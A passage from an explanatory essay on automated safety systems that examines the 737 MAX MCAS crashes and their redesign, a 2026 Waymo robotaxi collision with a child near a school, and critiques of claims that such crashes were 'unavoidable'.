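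Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. An early design allowed only 0.6 degrees and also required high g-force as a second signal before it would act. The version in service relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

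Limiting each activation therefore did not limit the total movement. The stabiliser could move nose-down by only about 5 degrees, so two full activations without a correction could use up its whole range. Partial corrections only delayed this. If the pilots reversed 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the nose-down setting would still grow by half a degree every cycle.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. The first officer then took over and made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The sensor failure also set off a false stall warning and other alerts, which made the problem harder to diagnose.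 The flight manuals did not explain MCAS.

After that crash, Boeing reminded pilots that they could cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew did this and had the manual wheel as a fallback, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser with it. MCAS, the protection system that had failed, had helped to create these conditions. Flight data indicate that the crew restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

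The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with these changes to MCAS:

| Feature | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, with MCAS disabled for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One for each high-angle event |
| Authority | Could exceed what pilots could counter with the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the column alone |

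The revised MCAS design gives up some protection to prevent harmful interventions. A single failed sensor can now disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, even if the aircraft later needs it. This is acceptable because pilots can fly without MCAS and rarely need it. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance also stays off after such a failure. Switching off the system would not be enough for a driverless car's only brakes, because the car would then be unable to stop.

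### A child hit near a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger and turned onto a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and quickly crossed the road between it and the large SUV ahead.

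The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stayed in its lane while a remote worker called the emergency services, and it moved to the kerb only after the worker sent directions. Critics said the Cruise car should have waited in this way.

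Waymo said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. Waymo models how an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict would react once the child is visible. The model leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the school, the time of day and the stopped cars. Koopman considers a child stepping out from between cars at drop-off time an ordinary event that a driver should expect.

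Waymo's own figures show how much a lower speed could have helped. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

A Waymo travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point. The human driver in Waymo's model would have stopped in time only from √(17² − 14²), or about 9.6 mph, or less. These figures are conservative, because a slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect. By this measure, the robotaxi's faster reaction allowed it to stop in time from a speed about 6 mph higher than the human driver could, but slowing down by 2 mph could have prevented the collision.

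The best reply to Koopman is that caution also has drawbacks. If someone could step out three metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car could go no faster than 10.5 mph and still stop in time. Few people would accept driving that slowly past every parked car in a city. It is much more reasonable for a few minutes outside a school, so a driving system has to recognise when the risk is unusually high.

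The Waymo was travelling 8 mph below the limit. It may already have slowed for the school, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. NTSB's preliminary report, published on 3 March 2026, does not establish which and gives no probable cause. NHTSA had opened a separate preliminary evaluation on 28 January, which Koopman says will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution. NHTSA's opening document describes the SUV as double-parked, while NTSB's later account, based on video, places it in a queue at a stop sign.

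Koopman makes the same objection to a statement by Zoox, another robotaxi company. One of its cars hit an opening car door on 17 January, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. A careful driver might have slowed or moved over after noticing someone in the parked car. Cruise likewise wrote in 2024 that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman in San Francisco, although Exponent had calculated that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her.

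### What the investigations leave uncounted

Investigators examined these events because people were hurt. Their reports explain how each intervention failed, but like the collected reports of stalled robotaxis, they do not show how often similar interventions fail or succeed. Uber's one-second pause may have prevented many unnecessary emergency stops. If it prevented 500, and one in 100 would have led to an injury, it prevented five injuries. The NTSB's report does not count these stops, so it cannot show whether the pause did more harm than good. It does show that the car could have braked harder after the pause.

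Larger sets of reports help only if they include what would have happened without the intervention. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, refers to 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of them with injuries. Some of the pedestrians in the other 1,108 reports may never have been in danger, so those reports do not necessarily describe successful interventions.

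Successful interventions can also go unrecorded. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Their notes for the mechanics did not mention the stall warning or how they had stopped the unwanted movement, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. Investigators reconstructed the events of the earlier flight only after the crash.
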